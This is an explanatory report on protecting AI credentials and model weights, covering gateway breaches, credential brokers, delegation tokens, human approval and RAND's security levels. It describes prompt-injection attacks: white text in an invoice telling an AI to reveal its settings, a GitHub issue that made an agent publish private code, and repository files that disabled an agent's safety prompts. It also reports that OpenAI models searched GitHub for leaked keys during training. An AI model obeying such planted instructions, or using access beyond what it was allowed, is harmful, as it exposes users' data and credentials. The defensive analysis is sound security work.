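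After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a separate repository and stopped using a permanent publishing token. PyPI instead accepted a short-lived identity token from the release system, as OpenAI and Anthropic do from a GitHub job. This closed the route that the March attackers had used, so the October intruder had to take over the release system itself. That system signed the malicious version as genuine, which made it more convincing.

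In November, LiteLLM also stopped signing its releases with a stored key. The new method ties each signature to the system that made the release, so there is no signing key to steal, unlike at HashiCorp. This method would not have exposed the October release, because that release came from LiteLLM's own system.

Users could have avoided both attacks more simply by waiting a day before installing any new version, because both malicious packages were gone within three hours. But waiting to install a security fix is risky, because the fix shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. LiteLLM says AI agents have made this worse, and it now gives some customers fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. A sensible rule is to wait by default and make an exception for a security fix that someone has checked.

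### AI agents that search for gateways

In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers were using AI agents to look for exposed gateways. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses an AI agent to test systems for weaknesses. They targeted LiteLLM and Dify, a tool for building AI applications, because both store keys for other services.

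Amazon's evidence comes from decoy servers that had recorded the campaign since October 3, so it doesn't show how many real gateways the attackers got into. Wiz's scan suggests some attempts would succeed, since an agent can try "sk-1234" with a single request. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) extends the warning to two similar products, One API and Open WebUI.

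Application Security Standards recommends keeping the gateway's administration pages off the public internet and exposing only the address that handles model requests, and only if outsiders need it. This would stop most searches of this kind, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, which arrived as an update and ran inside the network.

It also recommends moving provider keys from the gateway's database into a vault. That protects against an intruder who copies the database, but not against one who controls the server and can fetch the keys the same way the gateway does. Temporary tokens would help more where the provider accepts them.

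The provider's own limits still work when the gateway has failed. The insurer could create a separate provider key for each team, with a hard cap at the provider equal to the team's gateway budget. A thief who took all three keys could still spend up to $18,300 a month, not much less than the account's $20,000 cap. But no fault in the gateway would raise the interns' $300 cap, and the provider's usage report would show which key the thief was using.

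## Keeping credentials out of reach of AI agents

An ordinary program sends its key where its code specifies, but an AI agent chooses its next action based on the text it has read, some of which comes from strangers. The thief at METR got a working API key by asking an agent for it.

A thief can attack an agent through the documents it reads, without talking to it directly. Suppose the insurer turns its claims assistant into an agent that reads customers' emails, opens the attached repair invoices, looks up policies and sends replies. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to include its settings in the reply. The claims handler doesn't see this line, but the model receives it along with the insurer's own instructions and may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, and filters don't reliably stop it. *API Secrets Should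 Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of ten defenses that found none of them robust.

The agent can only reveal a key that it can read, so the safest approach is to keep the key away from it.

### How keys get into an agent's text

People often give the agent the key themselves. A claims handler who wants a report from another system might paste that system's API key into the chat. The software saves the message in the conversation history and may also copy it into a memory that the agent searches in later conversations, and into a log for developers. The agent may write the key into a script, and if the script fails, the error message may repeat it. Deleting the original message doesn't remove these other copies. Keys also reach agents through their standing instructions and tool settings files, which some users publish by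 accident.

The safety of each copy depends on the company that stores it. In November 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, obtained transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking application. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that this affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most of the transcripts didn't identify the writer or the workspace. Notion still told affected customers to replace any password or API key they had pasted into the chat, because a thief can use a key without knowing whose it is.

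Agents may also expose credentials in text they publish. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a search for strings that look like credentials found 572 matches in posts by 101 agents. The search checked only the format of the strings, so the count may include made-up examples, keys that their owners had already revoked, and repeats of the same string.

In the study of finished web pages described earlier, about 17% of the strings that looked like OpenAI keys worked, but across all services the share was below 0.1%. At those rates, the Moltbook strings would include anywhere from about 100 working keys to one or none. Finding the actual number would require testing each string with the service that issued it.

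### What a credential broker does

A credential broker keeps the credential and makes the call for the agent, adding the credential only after the request has left the agent. Vault, by contrast, delivers the credential to the program that needs it and can't control what happens to it afterward.

Suppose the insurer's agent needs repair invoice 4471 from a garage network's website.

1. The agent names the service and the action it wants. It has a list of service names but no keys.
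2. The broker checks which agent is asking, and for whom, and whether the insurer's policy allows this action.
3. The broker takes the garage network's key from its store and adds it to the request.
4. It sends the request only to the address that an administrator approved for that key.
5. When the reply arrives, the broker removes any credential that the service has repeated in it, for example in an error message.
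6. It records the agent, the user, the action and the result, and leaves the key out of the log.

With invented names, the request changes like this on the way:

```
From the agent:    garage-invoices   GET /invoices/4471

From the broker:   GET https://api.garages.example/invoices/4471
                   Authorization: Bearer [the key]
```

The hidden line in the invoice can no longer make the agent reveal a key, because the agent doesn't have one. If the line instead tells the agent to send a request to the attacker's website, the broker won't add a key to the request, because it has none approved for that address.

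For the second step, the broker can confirm the agent's identity with the platform that started it, as Vault did with the training job, so the agent doesn't need a password either.

The broker also has to run outside the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents in which settings files in a repository switched off the agent's own safety prompts. The agent had opened the repository as part of its work, so the attacker's text could change the controls meant to restrict the agent.

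A broker protects only the keys it holds, and an agent with open internet access may find others. OpenAI has reported that some of its models used leaked API keys (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). The insurer should therefore block every connection from the agent except the one to the broker.

### Sixteen tests of one broker

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Agents on Corvic's platform run their code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the system. The researchers ran code in the sandbox and looked for the credential where an intruder would look.

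Two experiments tested the broker, one with GitHub as the connected service and the other with FRED, a database of economic statistics. The expected result of each test was written down beforehand. Some tests checked that the broker worked, since a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. Others sent requests to places that should not receive the credential, including echo services, which return whatever they receive and would therefore have shown a leaked key.

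| What the tests checked | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the credential goes only to its own service | 7 | Three echo services received no credential, and OpenAI's API reported that authentication was missing |
| Whether the calling code can see the credential | 2 | A request prepared for GitHub contained no credential |
| The program's environment settings | 2 | None of 20 settings looked like a credential |
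| Files | 2 | None of 12 common credential files existed, and no folder of secrets was attached |
| Cloud identity services | 2 | Requests to Amazon's and Google's both timed out after six seconds |
| Whether an authorized call works | 1 | GitHub accepted the call and recognized the account |

All 16 tests gave the expected result. The call to FRED failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, and the broker was configured to send it in a header, a field that accompanies the request. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately because it concerned function, not security. Nothing leaked, but only one of the two connections worked.

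The failure also weakens some of the 16 passes. FRED would have given the same reply whether the broker had put the key in the wrong place or hadn't sent it at all, so a clean result from an echo service in that experiment might only mean that the broker wasn't adding a credential to anything. The GitHub experiment, which included two echo services and one unrelated API, is better evidence because the broker was demonstrably adding a working credential to calls to GitHub.

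There were also only 16 tests. A broker that leaked in 17% of situations would pass 16 randomly chosen tests about one time in 20. These tests weren't chosen at random, and the researchers say no meaningful error margin can be calculated from them. They searched for credentials mainly by the prefixes of common formats, so they could have missed a key in an unusual format.

Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, which is probably the most important omission. A website can respond to a request by directing the caller to another address. If a flaw in the approved service lets an attacker choose that address, a carelessly written broker might follow the redirect and send the key there. The tests also didn't cover what happens when an attacker controls the approved service, or whether the audit log is complete.

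The researchers ran the whole experiment in their own tenant, the part of the platform reserved for one customer, using connections set up for that tenant. It therefore didn't test whether one customer's agent could use another customer's credential. Testing that would require two tenants and permission to attack one from the other, and the result would be more credible if the tester didn't work for Corvic.

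### Opik and the address a key goes to

The fourth step, sending a key only to its approved address, fails if an intruder can change that address. This probably happened in October 2026 at Comet, which makes Opik, a tool for testing AI applications.

Opik can use one model to grade another's answers, which requires API keys. According to Comet's *AI Providers*, a user chooses a provider and saves a key. Opik then uses the key for test prompts and automatic grading. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the incident from a notice by Comet's Nimrod Lahav and from changes to Opik's code.

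Between October 24 and 26, an intruder used an API key from an inactive user account to enter several of Comet's internal test workspaces. Comet has no evidence that the key leaked from its own systems. The account had no administrator rights and couldn't reach customers' workspaces, but a flaw in the provider settings let the intruder obtain 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Comet hasn't explained exactly how a saved key could be stolen from Opik, but its fix suggests the method. Opik's settings page hides saved keys from everyone, but the software behind the page still uses them. If the saved settings pair a key with OpenAI's address, someone could change only the address, to a server they control, and run a test prompt. Opik would send the prompt there with the key attached, and the server's owner could read the key from the request.

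Opik now rejects any change of address unless the user enters the key again. This takes an honest administrator a few seconds, and it defeats the attack because someone who already has the key gains nothing by redirecting it. Comet also restricted which addresses these requests can reach, because the intruder had tried to use the same flaw against its other systems.

Other products apply similar rules. If a request changes the provider's address, version 1.84.0 of the LiteLLM gateway removes the stored provider credentials before forwarding the request. Redpanda's gateway for AI agents accepts only the provider's own addresses for Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform. A fixed list of addresses is stricter, but it doesn't suit a company that runs models on its own servers at addresses the vendor can't know.

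Developers can easily protect one address field and miss another. Before the incident, Comet had already added a check on the addresses to which Opik sends automatic notifications, but the checks on provider addresses came only with the October repair.

Permission to edit the settings was almost as powerful as permission to read the keys. A company that uses a broker should therefore let only administrators change an approved address, and send an alert whenever someone does. Comet had no such alert and learned of the theft from an AI provider. It has since started monitoring for changes to provider settings and for unusual outgoing traffic.

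Comet concluded from its access logs that the intruder didn't touch customers' data, accounts or provider keys. Companies that run Opik themselves still need the update, because earlier open-source versions contained the flaw. They also need to check two settings. A standard installation has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can edit the provider settings. The new address restriction is normally strict, but the two usual installation methods set it to "relaxed", which turns off protection against requests to internal systems.

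Brinsa suggests that companies choosing such a tool test it by creating a user, removing that user from a workspace, and checking how long the user's API key keeps working. The insurer should also give the tool its own provider key, so that revoking that key after an incident like Comet's doesn't stop the claims assistant.

### The broker as a target

Services that store keys for many customers attract attackers just as vaults and gateways do, and intruders breached several in 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into an Amazon cloud account at Braintrust, another maker of AI testing tools, and compromised the provider keys stored there. Braintrust discovered the breach on May 4 and emailed its customers the next day. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026)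 reports that a breach at OpenCode, whose coding agent works with many providers' models, may have exposed the stored keys of 1.4% of its Console users.

A third case involved Composio, which works much like a broker, connecting AI agents to outside services and holding users' credentials. Mintlify, which used Composio for its own agent, said in May that an intruder might have accessed some of these credentials. Mintlify revoked everything it had issued to Composio, but said only that it had "attempted" to revoke its customers' credentials.

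A broker is usually still worth the risk, because a few engineers can protect one store better than all employees can protect their chats. But a company that rents a broker also depends on the vendor's security. The insurer can limit the damage by giving the broker keys with narrow permissions and spending caps set at the providers, and by keeping its own list of the keys the broker holds so that it can revoke them all the same day.

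### What an agent can do without seeing the key

A broker doesn't stop an agent from using its access for the wrong purpose. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub. The attacker put instructions in an issue, a note about a problem, in a public repository. An agent read the issue and followed the instructions, copying the contents of the user's private repositories into a public proposal for a code change.

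Nobody stole a key in that attack. If the agent had used a broker, the broker would have received requests to GitHub's correct address from a known agent acting for a real user. Checking the destination wouldn't have helped either, because the agent both read the private code from GitHub and published it there.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a deputy into using the authority it has. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should decide on each tool call separately, based partly on where the idea for the action came from. The claims handler's request can justify looking up a policy, but a sentence in a customer's attachment can't justify emailing that policy to someone else, even though the agent is allowed to read attachments and send email.

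This is hard to enforce because the model mixes everything it has read, so its proposal to send an email doesn't show whether the handler or the attachment prompted it. The system would have to track sources separately from the model, for instance by blocking emails to new addresses once the agent has opened an outsider's document. That rule would also block a legitimate reply to an address printed on the invoice.

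Actions that are each permitted can also add up to something nobody would approve. Suppose the insurer's policy lets the agent read any claim, one per request. At one request a second, it could copy 3,600 claims in an hour. A limit of 100 claims per handler per day would stop it in under two minutes and would rarely affect a person who typically opens 60 a day. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the two main gaps in current systems, along with checking each action while the agent runs.

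Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for a credential kept where the agent's code runs fell from 20 to 4. Prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments about their employer's product, but the relative size of these reductions is plausible because the broker hides the key without reducing what the key can do. The score for a key pasted into a prompt also fell, from 25 to 4, but that assumes people stop pasting keys, which a broker makes unnecessary but doesn't prevent.

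### Permission for one task

The attack through GitHub worked because one token covered every repository the user could reach. If the agent's task was to answer an issue in a public repository, a token for that repository alone would have been enough, and it would not have exposed the private code.

It is hard to know in advance what access a task needs. An administrator can predict the needs of a nightly training job, which does the same thing every time. An agent investigating a suspicious claim may discover halfway through that it needs the garage's earlier invoices. If the token doesn't cover them, the agent stops and someone has to extend its access. People interrupted this way ten times a day will start issuing broader tokens.

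The service must also offer permissions that are narrow enough. If it offers only a token for the whole mailbox, the insurer can still have its broker refuse everything except replies to the current customer. But the broker must then interpret requests to the service in detail, and somebody has to update its rules when the service changes.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

If the agent uses one service account for every claims handler, it may fetch a file for someone who isn't allowed to see it. A delegation token avoids this by naming both the person who assigned the task and the agent carrying it out. OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another, includes a procedure for issuing these tokens.

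The agent should then have only the permissions that the handler, the company's rules and the task have in common:

token's permissions = handler's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

The table applies this formula to an agent that is handling claim 4471.

| Action | Handler may do it | Agents may do it | Task needs it | Token permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
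| Read other claims | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approve the payment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read the fraud team's notes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's token should permit no more than the first agent's. In Ganesan's design, the second token can't add services or actions, or last longer. A mistake further down the chain then can't give any agent more access than the handler delegated.

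Delegation tokens help with audits because the policy database's log now records both the handler and the agent. The log still doesn't show whether the handler wanted the action. If a hidden instruction makes the agent read claim 4471 and email it to a stranger, the log will correctly name the handler and the agent, just as it would if the handler had asked for this.

Most delegation tokens are also bearer credentials, and the application that receives them has to store them. In April 2026, Check Point (2026) reported an intrusion at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. The intruders had stolen OAuth tokens from another company, Context.ai, and used them to get in through a connected application. They reached employee information, internal logs and some of the settings that Vercel's programs use. Vercel said these didn't include its most sensitive secrets.

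### Human approval of single actions

A person can catch a misuse that the formal rules allow. For example, if the agent tries to email a customer's file to an unknown address, the claims handler can see that the address is unrelated to the claim.

Each approval must cover exactly one action. In Ganesan's design, the handler's phone shows a summary of the request, and the handler approves it with a passkey. The phone signs a fingerprint of the whole request, including the service, the action and a number that the service uses only once. If an attacker changes the recipient afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the attacker resends the approval, the service rejects it because the number has already been used.

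A component outside the agent should write the summary, because the hidden instruction that made the agent write the email could also make it describe the email as harmless.

The main objection to having people approve an agent's requests is that they can't keep up. If the agent makes 2,000 requests a day and each takes ten seconds to review, reviewing them all would take more than five and a half hours, and few people would read the last thousand carefully. If only payments and emails to new addresses need approval, that might leave 30 requests, which would take five minutes. Kenney and colleagues suggest requiring approval for transfers, deletions, publication, changes of permission, bulk exports, changes to live data and expensive calls. An attacker who knows the list can look for harmful actions that aren't on it, such as having the agent give its handler a false summary of an invoice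 so that the handler pays the wrong amount.

### Keys that stay in hardware

The remaining proposal is to keep private keys in a security chip, where attackers can't copy them. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Ganesan reports that the code copied 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, using AI tools already installed there to search for them. The attackers could then use those credentials from anywhere.

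Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, would give agents something close to a passkey. It is a separate program on the same machine as the agent.

1. It creates a different private key in secure hardware for each service the agent uses.
2. A person signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need separate approval, and an expiry time.
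3. When the agent wants to act, the software running it takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can't substitute another address.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request, including the address, the action and a counter that rises each time.
5. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the same private key.

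If someone managed to copy the key, the copy and the original would each keep their own count. Eventually the service would receive a number that wasn't higher than the last one and would revoke the key.

The authenticator also signs a record of every action it permits or refuses. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so removing a record breaks the chain. The services receive the latest fingerprint with each request, which gives them independent evidence if someone later rewrites the log. The chain covers only actions that need a credential. If the agent changes a file on its own machine, the authenticator has to rely on a report from the software that runs the agent.

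Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how often it blocks legitimate work. The design assumes that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights on the machine. Malicious code with the agent's own rights can't copy the key, but it can request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to refuse programs it didn't start, but on some operating systems it can't reliably identify them. The new signatures only work with services that support them. For other services, the authenticator would get an ordinary token and keep it away from the model, as a broker already does.

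The proposals protect against different attacks:

| Measure | Someone copies the credential | A hidden instruction goes beyond the task | A hidden instruction stays within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Keeps it out of the agent's reach | Blocks what its policy forbids | No protection |
| Permission for one task | Limits the damage | Blocks it | No protection |
| Delegation token | Limits the damage | Blocks what the user or agent may not do | Records both names |
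| Human approval | Helps if the service itself requires the approval | Blocks it if the person notices | Blocks it if the person notices |
| Key in hardware | Prevents it | No protection | No protection |

The last column is the hardest to improve, because only the human approval might stop such an instruction. When an agent has to read strangers' documents, the insurer could reduce this risk by splitting the work between two agents. The first would read the attachments and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the amount and the date. The second would work from the form and have access to the policy database and email, but would never see the attachments. A dishonest invoice could still state a false amount, but it could not pass instructions to the second agent through a field that accepts only a number.

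### Where the standards stand

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to reach their tools, has authorization rules based on OAuth that provide for scopes and expiry times. By default, the rules produce bearer tokens, and Ganesan notes that the rules don't specify where the agent's software should keep its keys. Extensions can tie a token to a private key or use the identity of the platform that runs the agent. Another extension lets a company's identity provider decide which applications an agent may reach, so the insurer could cut off an agent's access in one place. That extension depends on the user's login and doesn't give the service evidence about how well the agent protects its key.

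Many tools don't follow these rules. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on API keys or similar permanent tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The number of tools is growing quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions instead of only fetching information.

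NIST's token guidance of September 2026 doesn't settle how a service should identify an agent or verify what authority its user delegated to it. NIST and CISA were still working on their guidelines for agent access when it was published. In the meantime, a company that wants to use an MCP server with a permanent key can put a broker between the agent and the server, and create the key with as few permissions as the service allows.

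## Access to model weights inside AI companies

A developer can revoke a stolen API key, but not a copied file of model weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on rented computers indefinitely, outside the developer's logs, filters and monitoring.

According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, one model that was among the most capable of its time has certainly leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second has too. RAND cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

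### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gave companies and governments a common scale for discussing this risk. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. It then defined five security levels (SLs), one that would probably stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls on weights |
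|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login factor, which may be a text message; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys; weights only on servers; a log nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the file; approval by two people for sensitive code; few copies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware; a 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles weights |
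| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defense |

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. One group covers existing credentials, which an attacker can get by deceiving employees, guessing passwords, finding exposed keys or expanding a minor permission into a major one. In the other eight, the attacker:

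- runs unauthorized code
- breaks the access control system
- goes around that system, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights
- attacks the AI software or reconstructs the model from its answers
- eavesdrops or reaches isolated networks
- enters the building
- tampers with a supplier's product
- recruits or coerces people

Good protection against one group of attacks doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent login security could still have its model stolen from a forgotten test server.

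At RAND's security level 2 (SL2), researchers may copy weights to other servers, provided the company controls the copies or searches for them. At SL3, the weights are stored only in a few centrally managed places. RAND would let only 20 people make copies, and each additional full copy would require approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

Others have since built on the scale. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and data center operators, are working out how to reach SL5. The first version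 of their standard focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

RAND has extended its framework to research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an idea can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It mainly recommends dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. This conflicts with how most researchers like to work even more than restrictions on weights do.

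### Access for one purpose and a limited time

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before, without having determined that the model needed them. The company's report on the change describes more than 100 new security controls. One of them, which Anthropic calls two-party control, works like this:

1. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key.
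2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves or refuses it at the time.
4. If approved, the access ends by itself after a limited period.

If an AI company gives 200 researchers permanent access to its model weights, an intruder who takes over any of their accounts can reach the weights at any hour. Over a 30-day month, that is 144,000 account-hours of exposure. If each researcher instead gets access twice a month for four hours, the exposure falls to 1,600 account-hours, about 1% as much. An intruder can still wait for the next approved session or request access in the researcher's name, but the request creates a record and a colleague has to review it.

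Malicious software on an employee's laptop can act after the employee logs in, so RAND's SL2 requires employees to touch their security key for each sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last touch.

The second approval gives little protection if one intruder holds both people's tokens, as happened at LiteLLM. Anthropic's description mentions a physical key only for the person making the request, but the approver needs one for the same reason. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 addresses a similar attack, in which an intruder uses several employees' devices to propose and approve a change overnight. The wait gives someone else a chance to see the change.

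OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about its research systems. Several people had to approve access to storage containing sensitive weights, permissions could expire, and the network allowed outgoing connections only to listed destinations.

Programs open weights far more often than people do, and they can't touch a security key. RAND considers training, research, internal use and public service as separate environments, and a company can divide its service accounts in the same way. The divisions below are an illustration. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.)

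| Program | What its account needs | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read and write the checkpoints of its own run | Open other models |
| Public service | Load one released model | Change weights or open unreleased models |
| Evaluation | Send prompts and receive answers | Read weights |
| Transfer to a new data center | Read one model, once | Start without several people's approval |

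If a company uses one shared account, a flaw in its public service could expose every model it has. Separate accounts limit the exposure to the released model, which is still a serious loss, but the intruder can't reach next year's model or secretly alter the one in training.

### Researchers who need the whole model

People who study how a model works internally, or who look for the cause of a failed training run, need to read the numbers inside the model, which they can't do through prompts and answers. RAND concedes that popular software for this work gives its users the full weights, and so would not meet SL3.

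RAND suggests three substitutes. In the first, researchers use a narrow interface that the security team has examined. Designing one is harder than it sounds, because if a function returns even a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has every weight.

In the second method, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out very little data. In the third, they work without restrictions in a room with no network connection, and guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves. RAND would allow 100 people to use the second method and 50 to use the third.

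Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The limited-output server seems the best compromise, because researchers can run any computation on it and usually need only a chart or a table of results. However, people must learn new tools to use it, and a careless program could use up a month's output allowance in an afternoon.

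### How long a stolen file takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data turn the size of the weights into a defense. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate.

RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file of model weights. Models often still work well when each weight takes up only 4 bits, which would cut a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the invented 1,000-gigabyte file from the opening section to about 63 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

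| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1,000 GB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one account | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

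At one megabyte a second, which is slow for a data center, a thief could still copy the whole file in 12 days. METR took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen. A rate limit is useful only if copying the file takes much longer than the company needs to detect the transfer.

The last four limits come from RAND's examples, but the individual allowances could add up to far more than the suggested annual total. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the weights a year, and giving each researcher a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Those 50 allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of this file. One dishonest researcher could do little with a single allowance, but an intruder who controlled all the accounts could use the full 600 gigabytes, so the company also needs to limit the total.

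At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through cables that can carry only so much data, so an administrator's stolen credential can't raise it. But the limit covers every connection, including the one that delivers answers to customers. Five percent of 1,000 gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or 400 tokens a second at roughly four bytes per token. That is only enough to write answers for eight people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second.

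The company could build hundreds of these installations, but each would hold a copy of the same weights, and a thief could steal a different part of the weights from each. This helps explain why the experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. A strict limit is much easier to accept for a research cluster that serves no customers.

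Anthropic introduced limits of this kind with ASL-3 and called them preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet low enough in May 2025. Its report doesn't give the permitted rate. The company found that setting limits forced it to learn which data was leaving its systems and why, and that this made it better at detecting intruders.

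### Insiders and states

An employee who is allowed to access the weights already has a valid credential. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers "basic insiders", defined as only those people who have no access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated insider", and the standard does not guarantee protection against them.

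ASL-3 was therefore not designed to stop theft by the people who go through two-party control. The control still makes theft harder for them, because they have to give a reason under their own name and persuade a colleague. Needing two accomplices also raises a thief's risk of being reported. But a researcher with a genuine project can make an honest request and misuse the access afterwards, and then only the narrow interface or the output limit hinders them.

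When cloud partners host a company's models, the partners' staff become insiders too. Anthropic requires the partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against their own insiders, but it has to rely on them to supervise their staff.

For SL3, RAND recommends background checks, repeated screening of people with access, and an easy way to report concerns about colleagues. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The figure leaves out employees who were never caught. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights, with an alarm attached, on a server that nobody has reason to open, although many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

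States can steal model weights in ways that avoid the login. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack routes it listed probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for state hackers. A state can also train someone to apply for a job at the company, threaten an employee's family or put pressure on the company through an investor. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover attacks by state programs that specifically target Anthropic. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, its highest security level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

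Better credential management alone would do little against such an operation. Hardware output limits are more effective because they slow an intruder who exploits an unknown software flaw as much as one who uses a stolen login, but they don't stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the physical systems they run on. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, and they must include insiders.

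The Code's measures for unreleased weights resemble RAND's. They include strong encryption, multifactor authentication, hardened interfaces (for example, with output limits), a review of access permissions at least every six months, and a register of every device and location that stores weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but less specific. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't require security keys, second approvals or any particular security level, so a company with weak practices could comply by describing them accurately.

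The two texts differ most on what a company must report after a theft.

| | EU Code of Practice (2025 text) | California SB 53 (as signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Does theft of weights alone require a report? | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Usual deadline for the first report | 5 days | 15 days |

A thief can run stolen weights in private, so the developer may never learn whether anyone was hurt. The most serious kind of theft could therefore go unreported for years under California's definition.

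### What outside evaluators can check

Most of what is publicly known about these controls comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentions several security certifications and outside audits that led to important suggestions for improving the design. It also lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, which shows that daily practice did not fully match the written rules. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the 5% that RAND suggests for a large company at SL3. An outsider can't tell from these percentages whether anyone could copy the model weights.

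Anthropic has since changed how it accounts for such risks. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). The version that took effect on July 8 includes Risk Reports and rules for outside review of them (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). According to Anthropic, an April revision let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

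In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. This arrangement is a sensible precaution after the theft from a METR researcher's own server, because each evaluator's account is another credential that an intruder could steal.

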